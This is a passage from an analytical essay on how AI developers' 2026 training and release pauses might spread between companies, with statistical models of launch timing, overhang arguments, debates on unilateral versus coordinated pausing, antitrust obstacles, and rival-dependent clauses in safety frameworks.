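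Putting the promises into practice took longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on October 15 that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had employee-like access. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic therefore took about a month, and OpenAI about two.

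The terms also differ. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The two arrangements would be the same type of event in a count of adopters.

OpenAI's decision is best read as an answer to Amodei's invitation, but OpenAI was already moving in this direction. In July it had brought in METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, to assess the Hugging Face incident. METR works with both companies, so its staffing may also have affected when each arrangement could start. If so, some of what looks like imitation in the timing would be due to a common cause.

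### Launches continued

Developers kept releasing models throughout these weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates the launch of Mythos 5.1 to September 1, the day after Anthropic described its pauses. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing that much of its work on Astra models was on hold. Three days after the launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had made enough progress on safety to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organization.

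Both companies launched models again on September 22, ten days after their leaders had agreed on the need for a slower pace. The launches are consistent with the statements being sincere, because Amodei and Altman both said that pacing would not mean stopping, and a model ready for launch has already been through most of its training. A pause in August would mainly delay models due months later. September's release dates show no slowdown after the announcements, and the month was busier than usual.

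### Why statements spread faster than halts

The time between a rival's announcement and the response varies enormously with what the response requires.

| Response | Time after the rival's announcement |
|---|---|
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse Amodei's essay | 1 to 9 hours |
| OpenAI promises embedded evaluators | At most 4 days |
| Anthropic discloses incidents after OpenAI does | 9 days |
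| OpenAI names its embedded assessors | About 2 months |
| A developer clearly copies a rival's training halt | No case in this sequence |

A company can switch off a training run in hours, but matching a rival's halt that quickly is harder because managers must first decide which runs to stop, for how long, and whether the rival has really stopped. Outsiders usually can't see inside a company's training systems. If the rival keeps going, the company that stopped has lost time and left expensive computers idle. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter similarly describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

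Counting statements as pauses would therefore greatly exaggerate how contagious pauses are. Suppose an analyst counts ten "pauses" between July and November: the endorsements of the employees' letter by OpenAI and Anthropic, the four statements of September 12, and four actual halts. OpenAI announced halts on August 18 and September 25, and Anthropic on August 31 and November 30. Four of the ten events come within a day of an earlier one by another company. If the analyst treated those four as reactions, the triggered share would be 40 percent, which in a Hawkes process means a branching ratio of 0.4.

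None of the four actual halts came within a day of a rival's. The closest pair is 13 days apart, and Anthropic's pause had almost certainly begun before OpenAI published its account. OpenAI's second pause came 25 days after Anthropic's account and followed new incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic's training delay followed 66 days later, and Amodei said no incident prompted it.

Four halts are too few to rule out imitation. Even if each of the last three had a 30 percent chance of being a quick copy of a rival's halt, the chance of seeing no quick copies would still be about one in three.

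## What each explanation predicts if developers pause

In an invented example, one of three equal developers stops releasing models for a year. The industry's total releases fall by half if launches trigger extra launches at rivals, and by a third if the companies only respond to the same outside conditions. The explanations differ even more about what happens when a pause ends. In a second invented example, every developer pauses releases for six weeks. A Hawkes process predicts a quiet first week afterward, but a backlog of finished models could bring seven times the usual number of launches that week.

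### When one of three developers stops releasing

Suppose developers A, B and C have the same baseline rate μ. Each release directly triggers an average of 0.2 releases at each rival, and none at the company that made it. If each developer makes *r* releases a year, B's total is its baseline plus its reactions to A and C:

$$r = \mu + 0.2r + 0.2r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\mu}{0.6} = 1.67\mu.$$

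The industry therefore makes 5μ releases a year. The matrix formula Lima gives for average rates produces the same answer, but one equation is enough here because the developers are identical. If the industry makes 84 releases a year, counting every version, then μ is 16.8 and each developer makes 28.

Now A stops. B can react only to C, and C only to B:

$$r = \mu + 0.2r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\mu}{0.8} = 1.25\mu.$$

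B and C make 21 releases each, and the total falls by half to 2.5μ, or 42. Of the 42 missing releases, 28 are A's own. Those 28 would have directly triggered 5.6 releases at each rival. B and C each lose another 1.4 because each has fewer of the other's releases to react to.

If a common cause, such as new chips, speeds up all three companies, A's launches don't affect its rivals. When A pauses, B and C still make 28 releases each, so the total falls by 33 percent, from 84 to 56. Chance gives the same result. Growth does too, but only relative to what the total would have been that year without the pause. If B's and C's launches grew by 43 percent during the pause, as those of the five large American companies did from 2024 to 2025, they would make about 80 releases between them, and the total would hardly fall from 84.

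Under pull-forward, B and C respond to A's launches by releasing finished models early, say by up to 10 days, but they don't release more models. When A stops, B and C return to their own planned dates and still make 28 releases a year each. A 10-day slip moves at most 0.8 of a release per rival into the following year, so B and C together make about 54 or 55 releases in the first year and 56 a year after that.

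Rivals might also release more while A is paused, to win its customers or the press attention it would have had. In the model, this means that each release normally reduces the number of releases by others. Suppose each one prevents an average of 0.1 releases at each rival. A developer then needs a baseline of 33.6 releases a year to make 28. When A stops, the number of releases a year by each remaining developer is *r* = 33.6 − 0.1*r*, so B and C make 30.5 each and the total falls by only 27 percent.

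| How launches are linked | B and C, each | Industry total | Drop from 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each triggers extra releases | 21 | 42 | 50% |
| Common cause, or no link | 28 | 56 | 33% |
| Pull-forward | 28, on later dates | 56 | 33% |
| Rivals fill the gap | 30.5 | 61 | 27% |

One formula covers all the rows. If each release triggers an average of *c* releases at each rival, the total falls by

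$$\frac{1+c}{3(1-c)}.$$

The drop is 50 percent if *c* is 0.2, 33 percent if it is zero and 27 percent if it is −0.1. If triggering were half as strong as in the main example, with *c* at 0.1, the drop would be 41 percent.

A short pause would not show which explanation is right. If reactions fade at β = 0.1 per day, B and C would complete about 90 percent of their slowdown within a month. But in a six-week pause they would still make 5.3 releases on average, compared with 6.4 if they ignored A, and chance easily produces a larger difference. Over a full year, they would average 42 releases if they reacted to A and 56 if they ignored it, and chance typically moves either total by about eight. Common cause and pull-forward predict the same total, so telling them apart would require knowing when B and C had planned their releases.

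### Why an announced pause may not follow the old pattern

These calculations assume that B and C would react to each launch during the pause just as they did before it. That is doubtful, because an analyst would have estimated their reactions from normal competition, when no company had promised to pause launches.

Long gaps between launches are common even without a pause. The five large American companies averaged 6.6 launches each in 2025. If those launches came at random, a particular company would launch nothing in a given six-week period almost half the time. Rivals who see an ordinary gap may suspect that the company is about to launch something. If the company has announced a six-week pause, they know that it isn't and roughly when it will return. A model fitted only to release dates treats the two gaps as the same.

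The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship that holds under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behavior when the rules change. AI developers could change theirs before a pause begins. If the whole industry knew about a coming pause and moved up only the launches planned for its first two weeks, about three extra releases would arrive just before it started. If only one company paused, rivals could hurry to sign up its customers, or they could relax and test their own models for longer. Political pressure might persuade some rivals to stop too, and total releases could then fall by more than 50 percent.

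Long gaps between launches are also rare in the data. If a company launches at random, averaging 6.6 launches a year, the chance that it launches nothing in a given year is about one in 700. Meta came close, apparently releasing no frontier model between April 2025 and April 2026, and launches by the other large American companies didn't obviously slow down. This is only weak evidence against triggering, because Meta hadn't promised to stop and its rivals may never have paid much attention to its models.

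### Restarting after a release pause

Suppose all three developers stop releasing for six weeks. By the end, the effect of a launch made just before the pause has shrunk to

$$e^{-0.1 \times 42} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percent of its original size. With almost nothing left to react to, the companies restart at about their baseline rates. The industry's rate is then about 51 releases a year instead of 84, and it takes about a month to recover most of the difference. The Hawkes process predicts 1.1 releases in the first week, compared with 1.6 in an ordinary week.

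If A alone had paused, B and C would have kept launching, so A would resume at a nearly normal rate of about 25 or 26 releases a year, compared with its usual 28.

The weakness of this prediction is that the Hawkes intensity depends only on past releases. Finished models waiting inside a company have no effect on it. If developers kept finishing models at their usual pace during the pause, as many as

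$$84 \times \frac{42}{365} = 9.7$$

releases could be waiting at the end. Launching all of them in the first week, along with that week's normal 1.6, would give 11.3.

The real backlog would probably be smaller. Many releases are updates to earlier ones, and a company with three finished versions has little reason to launch the older two. If each developer released only its newest model, the backlog would shrink from nearly ten launches to three.

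A hazard model based on the time since each developer's last launch gives a similar number. If the daily chance of a launch rises in proportion to that time, each developer's chance after six weeks without a launch would be at least five times its average. Each would then have about a 95 percent chance of launching within a week. After a developer launched, its daily chance would drop to zero and start rising again.

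| Assumption about the restart | Releases expected in the first week |
|---|---|
| Hawkes process, no backlog | 1.1 |
| Common cause, no backlog | 1.6 |
| Hazard that rises with time since the last launch | About 3 |
| Every finished model released at once | 11.3 |

The hazard model seems the most realistic of these because it accounts for AI models finished during the pause without assuming that companies release all of them. It would still underestimate the number of releases just after the pause if companies had several unrelated products waiting, such as a flagship and a cheap model for a different market.

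No industry-wide release pause has happened yet, so these predictions can't be checked directly. The nearest case is July 2026, after the US government's restrictions on some Anthropic and OpenAI models ended. The large American companies made five launches that month, which is above average and consistent with a backlog, but chance alone would produce five or more in about one month in four.

### Restarting together or in turn

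A shared restart date is a common cause that the companies create themselves, and it could put several flagships on the market on the same morning. Outside evaluators could receive nine or ten models to test at once. Every developer would know when its rivals could launch, so missing the date would put a company at a disadvantage, and it might cut its final tests short. The same pressure leads to pull-forward in normal competition, but here it would affect every developer at once.

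The companies could instead restart in turn. Suppose A may launch again after four weeks, B after six and C after eight. The average pause is still six weeks and the total backlog is still 9.7 releases, but A would have 2.1 releases waiting on its restart date, B 3.2 and C 4.3, so the most that could launch on one day falls from 9.7 to 4.3.

Staggering might also weaken reactions. By the time B can launch, two weeks after A, the effect of A's first-day launches has fallen to about a quarter of its original size. But this helps only if the urge to respond does fade. If B has a finished model and a strong reason to respond to A, the rule only delays its response until the first day it is allowed to launch.

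The order would be hard to agree on. A would have four weeks to win customers before C could offer them anything new. The companies could draw lots or change the order each time, but the last developer in line would still have the most to gain from breaking the agreement. Delays could also undo the schedule. If A launches two weeks late, it launches alongside B. C might also offer a limited preview or cut its prices while it waits, so the companies would have to agree on whether those count as releases.

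### Pausing training instead of releases

A release pause keeps new models from customers, but training and research can continue inside the company. A training pause can slow both but leave the release calendar unchanged for months. Anthropic announced both kinds of pause in November 2026.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing by when developers build models above a given level of capability, not when the public can use them. By that standard, a release pause may achieve very little. It could even let a company concentrate on its next model with less pressure from customers, although the company would also lose revenue that pays for training.

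During a training pause, rivals watching for launches would have nothing to react to at first. In the three-developer example, each release leads to an average of 0.67 later ones, directly or through a chain of reactions. Delaying one release by six weeks also delays those later releases by six weeks, but doesn't prevent any of them.

A six-week training delay can slow progress by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is so low mainly because other research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run can start with better methods.

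That estimate covers only the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas. Keeping them off capabilities research for long enough could matter more than starting one training run late.

Some proposals instead restrict what a company does with a model after training it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that a waiting period can block public release, use inside the company, or the training of later versions. The post recommends blocking internal use but letting training continue, partly because better algorithms would accumulate during a halt in training and then take effect all at once.

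Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project's model suggests these would have more effect than the delay in pretraining:

| Measure | Estimated median delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
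| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The waits have more effect partly because they apply to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. They attribute the limited delay to companies continuing their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

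A company could also slow its research while continuing to release models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In one of their examples, that share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The timing of releases might change little under such a cap, especially if companies used the freed computing power to offer cheaper versions of existing models.

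### The argument that progress catches up

Critics of pauses have long argued that progress would speed up afterward and cancel much of the benefit. They call the stored-up potential an "overhang." AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, separates the conditions the argument depends on. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A policy stops developers from running larger training runs, but chips and other inputs keep improving.
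2. The policy ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the improved inputs into more capable models.
4. Capabilities then jump toward where they would have been without the pause.
5. Researchers get less time to study each level of capability, including the levels just below the most dangerous ones.

The third step matters most. AI Impacts describes two extreme cases. In one, a developer resumes at its old speed, so a six-week pause leaves it permanently six weeks behind. In the other, it catches up to its original trend. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two. How much a developer catches up also determines what it loses by pausing alone. With a three-month lead, it would lose about half of that lead if it resumed at its old speed, but very little if it caught up.

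A brief pause can leave a backlog of finished models without creating much of a hardware overhang. If the computing power available per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would improve by only about 3 percent during a six-week pause but would quadruple during a five-year one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which reviewed a debate about a proposed six-month pause, raised a different problem, that a short pause might not delay companies' next big training runs at all. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for those runs anyway.

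*Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"*, drafted in August 2023, challenges the assumption that inputs would keep improving as before, because a pause would reduce demand for chips, research, supporting infrastructure and new staff. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't do all of it at once when the pause ended. The essay also argues that researchers would lose much time with powerful models only if the jump after the pause took months, or perhaps a year, because they might have just a couple of years with them even without a pause.

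How much demand for chips would fall depends on what stops. If only the largest training runs stopped, companies would still buy chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so the objection is weaker for narrow pauses than for a general ban on AI research.

AI Impacts adds that progress in AI feeds back into further progress. New models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and developers learn from each large training run how to do the next. A company that paused would lose some of these benefits. The feedback is probably stronger now than when the essay was published, since AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. But the loss would come mainly from pausing training or internal use, because a company that only stops releasing models can still use new ones in its own work.

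Policy could also avoid the sudden ending in the second step. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising a limit on training, or replacing it with safety tests for large training runs. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, prefers adjustable pacing to a halt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht calls it a blunder to stop progress and resume later in a worse position. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* lists today's small compute overhang among Leicht's reasons for thinking AI is going well. If the overhang is small, a long pause could create a problem that doesn't exist now.

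### Evidence from past pauses

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for catch-up growth in other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs of cost, output and performance from a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies. He was looking for steady growth, followed by a pause with an outside cause, and then faster growth driven by better inputs.

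The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Jet engines had improved in the meantime, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the earlier trend before progress paused again. Very few people were trying to break the record, so even this case is a poor match for an industry spending heavily on AI.

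Progress in optical cables seems to have come closer to catching up fully after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause. The next generation required three changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when a policy stops work that could otherwise have continued.

Biology has a closer parallel to a safety pause. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After a conference at Asilomar the following year, strict guidelines replaced the halt. Regulators later relaxed some of them, but the rules remained tighter than before 1974. The catch-up argument usually assumes instead that all restrictions end at once. After a partial restart like this one, AI developers would release their backlog more slowly, since some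 finished models might not meet the new rules.

A commenter on Heninger's essay proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty limited warships, and the United States built an enormous fleet after the treaty system collapsed in the 1930s. Heninger found that the tonnage figures were unreliable, sometimes apparently by a factor of ten. World War II is also a simpler explanation for the building, because the United States would have needed many more ships even if there had been no treaty.

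More usefully, the same commenter noted that progress could be unusually fast in the year after a pause even if the technology never returned to its old trend. Safety researchers would still have to deal with that burst, so the absence of full catch-ups in Heninger's data doesn't remove the concern.

Heninger concluded that progress after a temporary AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump back to the pre-pause trend. The historical record supports this as a starting assumption for pauses lasting years, although it contains few close comparisons. It is much less informative about a six-week release pause, because annual data on cost and performance would hardly show one, and the models that might launch together afterward would already exist.

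## Pausing alone, conditionally or together

If one developer paused, its rivals probably wouldn't follow, because they would often gain more by continuing. A developer can limit its losses by planning to resume if no rival follows. A joint pause could achieve much more, but developers would need a way to check on each other and probably a law that lets them cooperate.

### Would rivals follow?

The argument that a pause would spread runs as follows:

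1. Rivals notice that a developer has paused.
2. They believe the pause is real.
3. The pause makes stopping more attractive to them than continuing.
4. They are able to stop.
5. They therefore pause too.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Suppose, for illustration, that their chances are 95, 60, 20 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. A rival would then follow about 8 percent of the time. If better proof that the pause is real raised the 60 percent to 90, the chance of a rival following would increase only to 12 percent. Tripling the 20 percent chance that stopping is more attractive would instead increase the chance of a rival following to 24 percent.

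A developer can easily tell rivals about its pause, but convincing them that it is real is harder. When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could also check whether training had stopped, but not whether the company had planned to stop anyway.

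Rivals may also doubt the motive. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for the option of a pause, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A competitor could reasonably suspect that a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's position.

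The premise about incentives is the weakest. Let *S* be what developer B gains if everyone pauses, *G* what it gains by continuing while developer A is paused, and *L* what it loses by pausing while a third developer, C, continues. If A has paused and C will pause with probability *p*, B does better by pausing only if

$$pS - (1-p)L > G.$$

Suppose *S* is 10, *L* is 6, and *G* is 4 whatever C does. B prefers a general pause to racing ahead, but it should follow A only if C has more than about a 63 percent chance of following too. If there were two other rivals instead of one, deciding independently, and B lost *L* unless both paused, each would need about a 79 percent chance of pausing for B to follow A.

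A developer that pauses also makes *G* larger for everyone else, because its customers become easier to win. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) makes a related argument about safety in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. In his view, developers need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and if the leaders stopped, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

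Companies match some of each other's safety practices. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, is highly critical of Anthropic but thinks it has probably improved its competitors' practices. Amodei attributes this kind of influence mainly to recruitment and adds that it works best when the company setting the example is ahead. The longer a company pauses, then, the more of its lead, and therefore its influence, it may lose.

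People can easily support restraint in general without changing their own plans, as the 2023 call for a six-month pause shows. Gizmodo notes that Elon Musk signed the open letter, that no policy followed, and that a few months later he launched a company to compete with the existing developers.

Stopping is itself a smaller obstacle, at least for short pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training in 2026, and OpenAI dropped a planned launch. A long halt would be much harder for companies that depend on investors and have already paid for their data centers.

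### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

In *Against SURA* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety advocates have become too attached to unilateral pauses. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness," the view that companies worried about AI should stop even if others continue, and that their employees should quit. Alexander contrasts this view with two broader plans.

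Plan A is a worldwide pause, preferably lasting decades. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on one. Under it, the leading companies that take seriously the problem of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) pause together for as long as their lead over less careful competitors allows. They use that time to study very advanced models, then release a superintelligent system they hope is safe just before those competitors can release theirs.

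Alexander's argument against SURA has roughly four steps:

1. A global pause would be best, but it may not happen.
2. If it doesn't, survival may depend on careful companies being ahead and having strong alignment teams.
3. If careful companies stop and their employees quit, less careful companies will lead.
4. Stopping alone therefore sacrifices the backup plan, for little or no improvement in the chance of a global pause.

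The last step is the most disputed. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Plan C may account for many of the good outcomes. But Mowshowitz expects, with some uncertainty, that reasonable forms of SURA would help even Plan C, and thinks resignations do raise awareness. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to accelerating, because it asks the supposedly good companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

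Plan C also depends on having a lead over rivals that can be used for a pause. CA23 estimates that Anthropic's lead will likely be less than a month. That would leave very little time for difficult research, unless its closest rivals joined the pause and the relevant lead became the group's lead over everyone else.

Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of unilateral pausing. Irving proposes that one developer stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The developer would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if the pause did not lead others to pause.

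This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and can return to the race. Suppose a developer waits six weeks for rivals to follow, and a successful general pause would last a year. If the chance of success is 5 percent, the developer loses an average of 5.7 weeks of its lead and gains an average of 2.6 weeks of general pause. At 20 percent, it loses 4.8 weeks of lead and gains 10.4 weeks of general pause. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much safer a week of general pause makes the world, and on whether the developer can recover some of the lost time.

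A company could also promise to pause conditionally, continuing to train but stopping if its rivals do. Irving argues that this isn't necessarily easier to agree to, even though the company gives up nothing at first, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing and why, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

If Anthropic had promised to stop whenever OpenAI did, its managers would have had to judge whether OpenAI's summer pause counted, while every day of delay cost the company money. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on some models for two weeks, but it continued other research and soon launched GPT-6 Astra.

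Release dates would hardly help to show whether a company has paused. If a company launches at random, at the 2025 average of 6.6 launches a year, about 5 percent of the gaps between its launches will last five and a half months or more. A pause would have to last about that long before chance became an unlikely explanation, and that is longer than the lead American companies usually have over one another.

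Irving's version has the same difficulty, because someone must decide whether rivals have followed before training resumes. But the company pauses first, so doubt about the evidence can't prevent the pause from starting, as it can under a conditional promise. The company can also define the pause to fit its own teams instead of negotiating a common definition first.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one company should pause before it knows that others will.

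### Amodei's steps and the six-week delay

Amodei's essay of September 2026 set out three steps for slowing the industry without halting it:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its safety commitments and examine its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
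3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone but would need partners for the other two. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

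The second essay, in November, turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. It would also give regulators a broader power to slow frontier development, under which they could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

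Anthropic's delay in pretraining partly demonstrated these principles. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The delay therefore depends on Anthropic's own work, not on its rivals' behavior. Anthropic hasn't offered to pause for longer if rivals pause too, and the delay doesn't end early if they don't.

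Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only 5 to 7 percent of that time. The group simulates timelines with and without a given measure, using a model in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Each estimate is the median of a wide range of outcomes.

Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In simulating longer waiting periods, Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, and called that assumption generous. A rule that covered only major new models would presumably achieve less.

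The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety research needs. Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. The group thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown that long would require an international agreement.

Amodei's own figures partly support the group. He describes a US lead over China of 6 to 12 months, so a domestic slowdown of a year or two would use it all up unless the United States widened the lead or China also slowed down. Amodei hopes to widen the lead with export controls on chips.

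The AI Futures Project would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This resembles Irving's proposal to stop first and restart if others won't follow, but applied to a country.

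### What an agreement would have to supply

If companies don't copy each other's pauses, an agreement must provide what imitation would not: a shared trigger, verification, a restart rule and legal cover. An early proposal dealt with all four. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, described this sequence:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
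3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could also sign an agreement, or hire one auditor to test all their models. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

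OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the voluntary version in the summer of 2026, when each paused some training after similar incidents. In the September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But the companies hadn't agreed in advance which incidents should lead them to stop work, or for how long.

A shared trigger gives a developer less reason to hide a dangerous result, because its competitors would have to pause too. It also exposes every developer to the others' false alarms. If each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance a year of failing a test by mistake, a shared trigger would cause at least one needless general pause in about 41 percent of years. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since it would stop the leaders too.

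Proposals also differ on what to measure. Amodei's capability thresholds are tied to the danger itself, but regulators would have to judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough. Lifland thinks such contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research and development, which is a cruder measure of danger but probably easier to audit.

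Verification has to show that every important participant has slowed down. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." Embedded evaluators could provide some of that verification if all the companies admitted them and let them report on the same questions. They would be much less useful against a developer that hid a training run in a data center the evaluators didn't know about.

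A restart rule needs a safety standard and someone to apply it. Anthropic can decide for itself whether its alignment and security are ready in January. In a joint pause, the developer with the strongest safety team might be ready first, and the others would want it to wait. A fixed date avoids that dispute but could end the pause before anyone has solved the safety problem.

Competition law makes such agreements risky for companies acting on their own. Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a major obstacle, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging." In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products is an obvious target. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that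 had banned engineers from competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

A company that pauses after seeing a rival pause, without any agreement, faces much less legal risk. Imitation is therefore the legally easiest way for a pause to spread, though the evidence for it is weak. Publicly inviting rivals to pause is less clearly safe, because American regulators have brought cases against companies for inviting rivals to collude, even when the rivals didn't accept. Those cases mostly concerned prices, so a call for safety rules is different, but a specific offer to delay a product if a rival does the same might attract regulators' attention.

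Companies can lawfully act together to ask the government for rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic did by endorsing the employees' letter in July. A law that required pauses would largely remove the antitrust problem and would also bind companies that had refused to join. OpenAI similarly said in June that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone," must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

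### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks already make their precautions depend on what competitors do. These clauses are the closest thing to a written rule for imitation, and several can lead developers to copy competitors' carelessness as well as their caution.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

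The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It recommends some of its measures to the whole industry and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The reasoning is that one company's protections do little if dangerous capabilities are available elsewhere.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while the lead lasts.

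| Developer | What a rival's conduct can change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's weak safeguards can justify lower requirements | Spreads laxity, within limits |
| Google DeepMind | Adoption may depend on others adopting similar measures | Either direction |
| Anthropic | Stronger efforts by rivals raise the standard it must match | Spreads caution |
| Anthropic | A rival that catches up removes the duty to delay | Spreads laxity |

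Suppose Anthropic has a two-month lead and its safety case is incomplete. If its rivals pause for a month, its lead may grow to three months, and the longest delay its policy requires would grow with it. If a rival instead rushes out an equally capable model, the policy no longer requires a delay, so the launch could end Anthropic's pause without making the world any safer.

The clauses don't make a chain reaction automatic. OpenAI's wording permits a change without requiring one, and its conditions would slow any decision. But the companies judge for themselves whether those conditions are met, and they do so when competition gives them the strongest reason to say yes. An outside evaluator could make both kinds of response more reliable by confirming what the rival had done.

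### China, enforcement and lost benefits

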